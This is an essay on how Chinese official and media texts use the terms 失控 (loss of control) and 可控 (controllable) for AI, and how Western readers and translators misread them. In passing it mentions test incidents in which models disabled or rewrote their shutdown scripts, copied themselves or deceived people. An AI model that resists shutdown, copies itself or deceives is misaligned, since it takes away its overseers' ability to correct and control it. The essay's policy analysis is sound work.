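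"System" could refer to anything from a hospital's scheduling software to a frontier model. The remedies are close monitoring of high-risk systems, audit trails, and 人工兜底 (rengong doudi), a "human backstop", or person who takes over when the machine fails. This last remedy assumes that a person can still take over, so the sense is the ordinary one, though "public safety" could include a serious accident.

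The article also weakens the sign of concern about alignment that Arcesati found in Xi's speech. Zhang Hongshi quotes Xi's distinction between inherent and secondary risks, and classes systems getting out of control as a secondary risk. One provincial scholar's reading doesn't settle what Xi meant, but editors at People's Daily evidently saw nothing wrong with it.

### Did usage change after July 2026?

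| Date | Who | What is 失控 or should be 可控 | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Xi | AI | Undecidable |
| April 2025 | Xi | AI (apart from chips and software) | Undecidable |
| January 2026 | Xi | Technology | Undecidable |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi | Not stated, presumably AI | Undecidable |
| 19 July | Xinhua | AI technology | Undecidable |
| 24 July | Zhong Yan, *Qiushi* website | OpenAI's models, then AI as a whole | Ordinary, then catastrophic |
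| 26 July | China News Service | OpenAI's models, then emergencies | Ordinary both times |
| 6 August | Meng Fanzhe, People's Daily | OpenAI's models | Ordinary |
| 1 September | Wang Lihong, internet regulator | Models in tests, then an "extreme" risk | Ordinary, then probably catastrophic |
| 13 September | Chen Yixin, State Security | 失控 absent from the six risks | None |
| 28 October | Hu Naying, Xinhua Daily Telegraph | AI in general | Undecidable |
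| 1 December | Zhang Hongshi, People's Daily | A system | Ordinary |

The clearest change is that from 24 July the leaders and Party writers in the table also wrote about particular models that had already got out of control. Until mid-July, they had written only about "AI" or "technology" that must stay controllable or might one day get out of control. Xi's speech and the break-in came within days of each other, so it is hard to say which mattered more. The speech made it safe for officials to repeat the word 失控. But Zhong Yan, Meng Fanzhe and Wang Lihong all support their warnings with the test incidents, which suggests that the news was at least as important.

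The incidents were also politically convenient. Chinese officials seldom call anything they are responsible for 失控, and the companies that had disclosed such incidents by the end of August, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, are American. Zhong Yan exploits this. Hu Naying, whose institute had reproduced the behaviour in China, preferred the word "overstepping".

There is much less evidence that the word's meaning became more catastrophic. TC260 had already written about AI threatening human survival in September 2025. After July 2026 the catastrophic sense appeared on a Party website and probably at a regulator's press conference, but People's Daily, which is more authoritative, kept using the ordinary sense. A dozen texts are too few to show how common each sense is in Chinese writing as a whole.

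Zhong Yan and Zhang Hongshi both quote Xi's Shanghai speech with approval. Its wording is broad enough for one of them to go on to discuss the end of life on Earth and the other to recommend audit trails.

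## How Western readers overread and underread the words

Xi's wording is as open to interpretation for foreign readers as it is for Chinese ones. Some foreign readers see 失控 (out of control) in an official document and conclude that the Chinese government fears a machine takeover. Others see 可控 (controllable), think of the Party's desire for control, and conclude that the document has nothing to do with machine takeovers. Few people would state either argument so bluntly, but spelling them out makes their weak steps easier to find.

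### From a word to a fear

The overreading has three premises:

1. An official Chinese text warns that AI could become 失控.
2. In writing about AI, 失控 means that AI escapes human control, with catastrophic results.
3. China's leaders fear what official texts warn of.

The conclusion is that China's leaders fear an AI catastrophe.

Western readers may be wrong to assume that an official Chinese text uses the word 失控. "Runaway" and "out of control" can translate several Chinese expressions, and the "official text" may be a scholar's commentary on an official website. These possibilities are only a reason to check the Chinese, because the assumption is often correct. Xi, TC260 and a deputy director at the internet regulator have all used 失控 in texts about AI.

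The warehouse robot counts against Premise 2. TC260 uses 失控 for one machine that disrupts a production line, and People's Daily used it for a few models in a single test. A defender of the argument could limit it to passages that describe a catastrophe, such as the one about a future AI competing with humans for control. Premise 2 would then be true, but the argument would no longer cover most of the texts.

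Premise 3 is harder to judge, because officials copy phrases from their leaders and committees list risks for the sake of completeness. Britain's National Risk Register includes volcanic eruptions, which presumably worry few ministers. But somebody had to propose the sentence about AI competing for control, and several superiors could have struck it out, so its inclusion is some evidence of concern.

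Some made-up numbers help to show how much. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% belief that China's leaders seriously fear an AI catastrophe. Suppose also that leaders with this fear would approve a vague warning about 失控 90% of the time, and leaders without it 60% of the time, because the warning costs them nothing. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading the warning are

(0.3 / 0.7) × (0.9 / 0.6) ≈ 0.64

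or a probability of about 39%. Now suppose that the state instead orders developers to test every large model for resistance to being shut down, and that fearful leaders are five times as likely as unworried ones to give such an order. The same calculation gives odds of about 2.1, or 68%. An expensive order tells the reader more than a cheap phrase.

The three premises also have to be true of the same text, and usually they aren't. Xi speaks for the leadership, but his phrase about preventing 失控 doesn't specify how bad the loss of control would be. TC260 describes an AI that fights humans for control, but it is a standards committee and doesn't speak for the leadership. A reader who combines Xi's authority with TC260's scenario may conclude that the Politburo fears an AI takeover, which neither text shows.

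### From a formula to a lack of fear

The underreading is shorter:

1. In Party writing, 可控 means under the Party's authority or made in China.
2. Official texts about AI reuse 可控.

The conclusion is that these texts express no concern about catastrophe.

The Economist's gloss on "controllable" comes close to premise 1. The best objection is that the word has also referred to control by others, including the bank in the 2014 technology rules, and that Xi himself allowed for imports that were 安全可控 (secure and controllable). But the premise is partly true. The state is the usual controller in Chinese domestic politics, so "under the Party's authority" is often a fair guess even when a text mentions only humans.

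Premise 2 is true, but TC260's most alarming passages, such as the one on models that disable their shutdown scripts, hardly depend on the word 可控. The argument is stronger for leaders' speeches, which consist largely of set phrases.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if a text about the Party's power can't also be about catastrophe. I see no reason to believe that. A party that wants to be in charge of everything has more reason than most to worry about a machine nobody is in charge of. A sceptic could reply that the two concerns compete for money and staff, and that engineers working on political test questions have less time to test for deception. That may well be right, but it is about what China does, and the argument was about what its documents mean.

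### Singer and the China Media Project

A disagreement from 2025 contains a bit of both arguments. That January, Singer's *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) described a "surprising consensus" among leading Chinese and American developers that AI needs safeguards. Singer, one of the two Carnegie researchers who analysed Framework 2.0, based this on a pledge that DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies had signed the month before. The pledge resembled the commitments that mostly Western companies had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and some of the wording was identical. Both sets of companies promised to be open about what their models could do and to red-team them, which means having testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

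The Seoul commitments are built around red lines, which are levels of dangerous capability at which a company has to act. Singer also noted that the Chinese pledge had no equivalent, and that it had more about data security and open-source models. Singer suggested that red lines might have looked too restrictive while the government was trying to show that it welcomed AI.

One of Singer's observations is a good objection to the underreading. He argued that Chinese institutions often launch a domestic version of a foreign idea in "Party-speak" before joining the foreign scheme, because an idea with Chinese roots is more likely to last. China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first international AI safety summit. If Singer is right, a Party formula can express a concern that came from abroad.

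Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, replied in July 2025. He thought that Singer, his Carnegie colleague Matt Sheehan and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark were too ready to believe that China and the West meant the same thing by AI safety. His main evidence was the content standard for chatbots, which lists 31 risks. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge had contributed to the standard, so Colville used it to interpret "AI safety and security" in the pledge, which he took to mean political security first.

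According to a set of sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standard, a model is supposed to know, for example, that campaigning for human rights can threaten state power. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and replied that the government was working hard to preserve every ethnic group's traditions. Alibaba's model suggested some programmes and also praised the government's efforts.

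This is strong evidence about political censorship but very weak evidence about whether the same companies check their models for deception or for help with weapons. A company can do both, just as an American company can filter out child abuse images and also test whether its models help with biological weapons. China has a limited number of large AI developers, so we would expect the overlap of ten companies whether the pledge and the standard meant the same thing or dealt with separate problems. Colville underreads 安全 (safety or security) in the same way that others underread 可控, though he draws a milder conclusion. He grants that some of the 31 risks match international standards and that scientists are right to discuss catastrophic risks across borders.

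Colville also overstates Singer's claim. Singer found "strong similarity" between two sets of promises, but Colville presents it as similarity in how the two AI communities think. Similar promises don't establish that, because companies can copy a promise without sharing the worry behind it.

The term "red-teaming" doesn't specify what testers are looking for. The Seoul commitments are about severe threats, while the content standard puts subversion first. A Chinese company could keep its promise to red-team by testing for either.

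I think Colville has the better case on priorities. A developer must file a public chatbot with the internet regulator before launching it, and the content tests are part of that process, whereas the pledge was voluntary. But Singer never denied that politics mattered. About two weeks before Colville's reply, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) described control and growth as the competing aims that had shaped Chinese AI policy since 2017. By September 2026, Singer was arguing in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (2026) that the two countries "cannot yet agree on AI's most serious risks" but could cooperate anyway.

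Colville's last point complicates the contrast. Some Western lists of catastrophic AI risks include authoritarian governments using AI to manipulate what people know, so tighter Party control is one of the catastrophes on those lists.

### MIRI's quotations in the original

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published its memo on "promising signals" from China soon after Xi's Shanghai speech of July 2026. The memo is three pages of quotations meant to show that China wants to coordinate on AI. The quotations matter a good deal to MIRI's case because it campaigns against building superintelligence and would need China's help to prevent it.

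The memo opens by saying that Xi "warned that AI could escape human control", but the words it quotes, "measures to forestall loss of control", don't refer to escape. MIRI's reading is a reasonable guess at what Xi had in mind, but the memo doesn't present it as a guess. The cut in the middle of the quotation is harmless because it joins two English sentences so that AI's "staggering speed" leads straight to the measures against loss of control, as in the Chinese.

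A second, more important omission is the sentence after the one about human control, in which Xi calls on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He names no country, but Chinese officials often make this complaint about American restrictions on chip exports. If an American negotiator took up Xi's offer, Chinese negotiators would probably soon raise those restrictions. The memo's "consensus-based global governance framework" comes from a different part of the speech, which is about the United Nations, technical standards and help for poorer countries.

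Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, is a better witness. The memo quotes his July 2023 speech to the Security Council on a "runaway wild horse", on risks beyond human control and on a stop button. He spoke in Chinese, and the UN's Chinese record of the meeting has all three:

- 脱缰的野马 (tuojiang de yema), "a wild horse that has slipped its reins"
- 超出人类掌控的风险 (chaochu renlei zhangkong de fengxian), "risks beyond humanity's control"
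- 摁下停止键 (enxia tingzhi jian), "press the stop button", which humans must be able to do at critical moments

Zhang never used the word 失控, but he was more explicit than Xi about who should be in control, and his call for a stop button is a concrete demand about machines. The horse image comes from a section on ethics, and the stop button from one headed 安全可控. So in 2023 a Chinese diplomat was already using that formula for the ability to switch AI off, which is evidence against the view that it is only about Chinese chips.

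Even so, the memo leaves out how Zhang introduced the danger. He said that whether AI turns out good or evil depends on how humans use and regulate it, and he singled out misuse, especially by terrorists and extremists, as a "major threat" to international peace. The memo does keep his demand that machines must not kill people autonomously, but in the Security Council that suggests weapons more than a chatbot that disobeys humans.

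Answering a question at Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned of a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. In the memo, the danger comes from "reckless competition among countries". The official English summary, *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, 2025), has "disorderly competition", a drier phrase that Chinese officials also use for price wars. In both versions, it is a race between countries that gets out of control. Ding also compared AI to a car on a fast road whose driver needs working brakes, which is control in its ordinary engineering sense. The memo's "Pandora's Box" is also Ding's phrase, but the reporter, Cao, added "of uncontrollable risks" in *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance* (2025).

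The statements about extinction come from scientists. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the same Security Council meeting that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term. He spoke in English, so the wording is his own and not a translator's, and he introduced his remarks as his personal view. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and spoke of existential risks. Both scientists were clear about how severe the risks are, but their statements don't commit the Chinese government to anything.

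The quotations are good evidence for MIRI's stated claim that China is willing to talk. Premier Li Qiang's call for a global framework "as soon as possible" supports that claim without mentioning any particular danger. But a reader who concludes that China's leaders fear extinction is attributing the scientists' fear to Xi.

### Two reports on the same day

On 14 September 2026, Reuters and Semafor gave their readers quite different ideas of what worried Beijing.

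*How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters article published in Singapore by The Straits Times, reports that the Chinese authorities take that risk seriously enough to plan for it. It cites the first two Frameworks, an expert commentary on the regulator's website about AI "breaking loose", Xi's line about human control, and guidelines issued in May for AI agents. The individual facts are sound, and the article labels the commentary as an expert's.

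The connection is weakest between the Frameworks and the agent guidelines, which Reuters describes as turning the principles into more specific rules. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" after data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. The Chinese is presumably 运行失控, the banking regulator's phrase. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from bad behaviour by agents, and users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. So the user is the controller, and the guidelines assume that control will be regained. The rules describe failures like an agent deleting the wrong files and are sensible for that purpose, though they might also help against something worse.

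Semafor's report, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026), leads with the essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, and highlights its warning about the threat to the security of China's political regime. Reuters cited the same essay for its warning that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Both warnings are among the six risks the essay lists, and each editor chose the one that fit the story they wanted, which was dangerous AI for Reuters and a nervous Party for Semafor.

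Chen's essay is poor evidence for or against Chinese concern about runaway AI, because he doesn't use the word 失控 and his ministry's job is to catch spies. Catherine Thorbecke's column in The Straits Times the next day, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), is more careful than most. She argues that Beijing's "more immediate nightmare" is people using AI to tear society apart, which allows for a less immediate fear of runaway AI.

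The second half of Semafor's headline is also easy to overinterpret. Beijing did reject American calls for a slowdown, which Donald Trump didn't want either. But the proposal came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), it included American curbs on China's AI. A government terrified of superintelligence might still refuse a plan that lets its rival decide who slows down.

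### Meaning, belief and action

Western readers who overread or underread these terms tend to confuse what a word means with what its author believes and what the state will do. On 19 January 2020, the Health Commission called the outbreak in Wuhan "preventable and controllable." The phrase was easy to translate, but it was much harder to tell whether the commission's experts believed it, and nobody could have predicted from it that Wuhan would be locked down within four days.

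Vocabulary is most useful for the first question. For the second, it helps to know whether people repeat themselves when they don't have to. Yi Zeng's record leaves little reason to doubt that he means what he says. He signed two open letters on AI risk in 2023, one of them about extinction. He told an interviewer in 2024 that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants, and in April 2026 he told a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe.

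Institutions are harder to interpret, because the people who run them and the people who approve them can have different motives. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, drew on dozens of interviews to study the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. They judged that its experts "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophic risks, but that the government probably backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. As of June 2025, the association showed few signs of taking on the testing of Chinese models, as one would expect if that was the government's motive.

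The top leaders rarely speak about AI without a script, so there is less evidence of what they think. Their private beliefs may be the one part of this subject that close reading cannot reveal.

It is easier to study what the state will do, because duties, budgets and penalties leave evidence. Testing duties are the most informative. China already requires companies to test chatbots for political content. A similar duty to test for deception or self-copying, backed by the power to keep a model off the market, would be far better evidence of concern about catastrophe than a speech about human control. The May guidelines on agents are a smaller step in that direction. According to the Reuters article, Chinese standards also allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, which is weaker evidence than a requirement would be.

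The national emergency plan lists AI safety among the things officials should monitor, which is a start. It would mean more if the authorities held a drill in which they had to shut down a data centre while a model inside it was copying itself elsewhere.

It also matters which officials have power. According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026), the security ministry and the internet regulator favor control, while the planning and industry ministries favor speed. Channing Lee works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with technological rivalry. A smaller group of Chinese researchers studies catastrophic risks, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has a framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. Lee thinks this group has much less authority than either of the others. The state wants the use of AI agents and smart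 devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, which suggests that officials don't expect a catastrophe soon, though they could still fear a distant one.

Priorities can also change faster than vocabulary. *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News from 20 September 2026, describes Chinese policymakers who had been more concerned with deepfakes and child safety but were now alarmed by how well the best models could hack. They fear attacks on China, and Beijing could act on that fear with hardly any change to its set phrases.

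Palmer (2026), in *Why Trump and Xi Won't Cooperate on AI Safety*, had expected little from Xi's visit to Washington later that month because the two leaders had fundamentally different ideas about the technology. Lee reports that they nevertheless agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to open a channel for reporting incidents, and that neither side agreed to slow anything down. Xi repeated that AI must stay under human control. He had been saying this before the channel existed, so readers could not have used the phrase to predict it.

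### Choosing the English

Translators can't settle what Chinese leaders believe, but they can avoid making the confusion worse. 失控 and 可控 each need several English equivalents.

| Chinese | What is going on | English that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 突发事件失控 | The response to a flood breaks down | Emergencies getting out of hand |
| 单体失控 | One warehouse robot stops a production line | A single unit malfunctioning |
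| 失控, said of weapons knowledge | Terrorists learn from a chatbot | Proliferation |
| 风险总体可控 | An official reassures investors | The risks are manageable overall |
| 确保人工智能可控 | A plan sets an aim | Ensure that AI stays under control |
| 人工智能完全失控 | Hinton estimates the chance of a takeover | Complete loss of control over AI |

"Loss of control" is the right translation of 失控 when an AI system, or AI as a whole, acts outside the limits people set, and in set phrases such as 防范失控. English-speaking specialists will tend to read the phrase in its catastrophic sense, so a translator who uses it for a small incident should make the size of the incident clear nearby.

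"Getting out of hand" works for crowds, rumours, prices and emergencies. It sounds too light for a war, where "spiralling out of control" is better.

"Malfunction" suggests that something broke. The word fits the warehouse robot, but not a model that rewrites its own shutdown script, because that model is working too well. It also doesn't fit a car on ice, which may have nothing wrong with it.

"Proliferation" makes clear that the weapons knowledge is spreading to people who shouldn't have it. But Chinese has a word for proliferation, 扩散 (kuosan), and TC260 chose 失控 instead. "Proliferation" therefore suits a summary, while a direct quotation should keep the official "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" and add a brief explanation.

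"Manageable" is usually a better translation of 可控 than "controllable" in an official assurance, because it conveys a judgement meant to reassure. It would be wrong in a description of a stop button. An engineer who calls a machine 可控 means that it responds to its operator's commands, while "manageable" implies that it is difficult to control.

When the Chinese is unspecific, the English should be too. Xi's 防范失控的措施 could become "measures to prevent loss of control", with a note that the Chinese does not specify what might get out of control or who would lose control of it. That is much safer than "measures to stop AI escaping human control", which adds the idea of escape, or "measures to prevent malfunctions", which rules it out. A note is worth including when the choice of translation would change a reader's idea of the danger, but it is unnecessary when the text is about a skidding car.

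Translating from English into Chinese requires the same care. An American's warning about "loss of control", translated as 失控, may mean anything from a takeover to a stuck robot. The sentence 人类永久失去对人工智能的控制 (renlei yongjiu shiqu dui rengong zhineng de kongzhi), "humanity permanently loses control of AI", is clumsy but hard to misunderstand. The people who run the new incident channel will need sentences like that, along with an agreed list of incidents that warrant a call.
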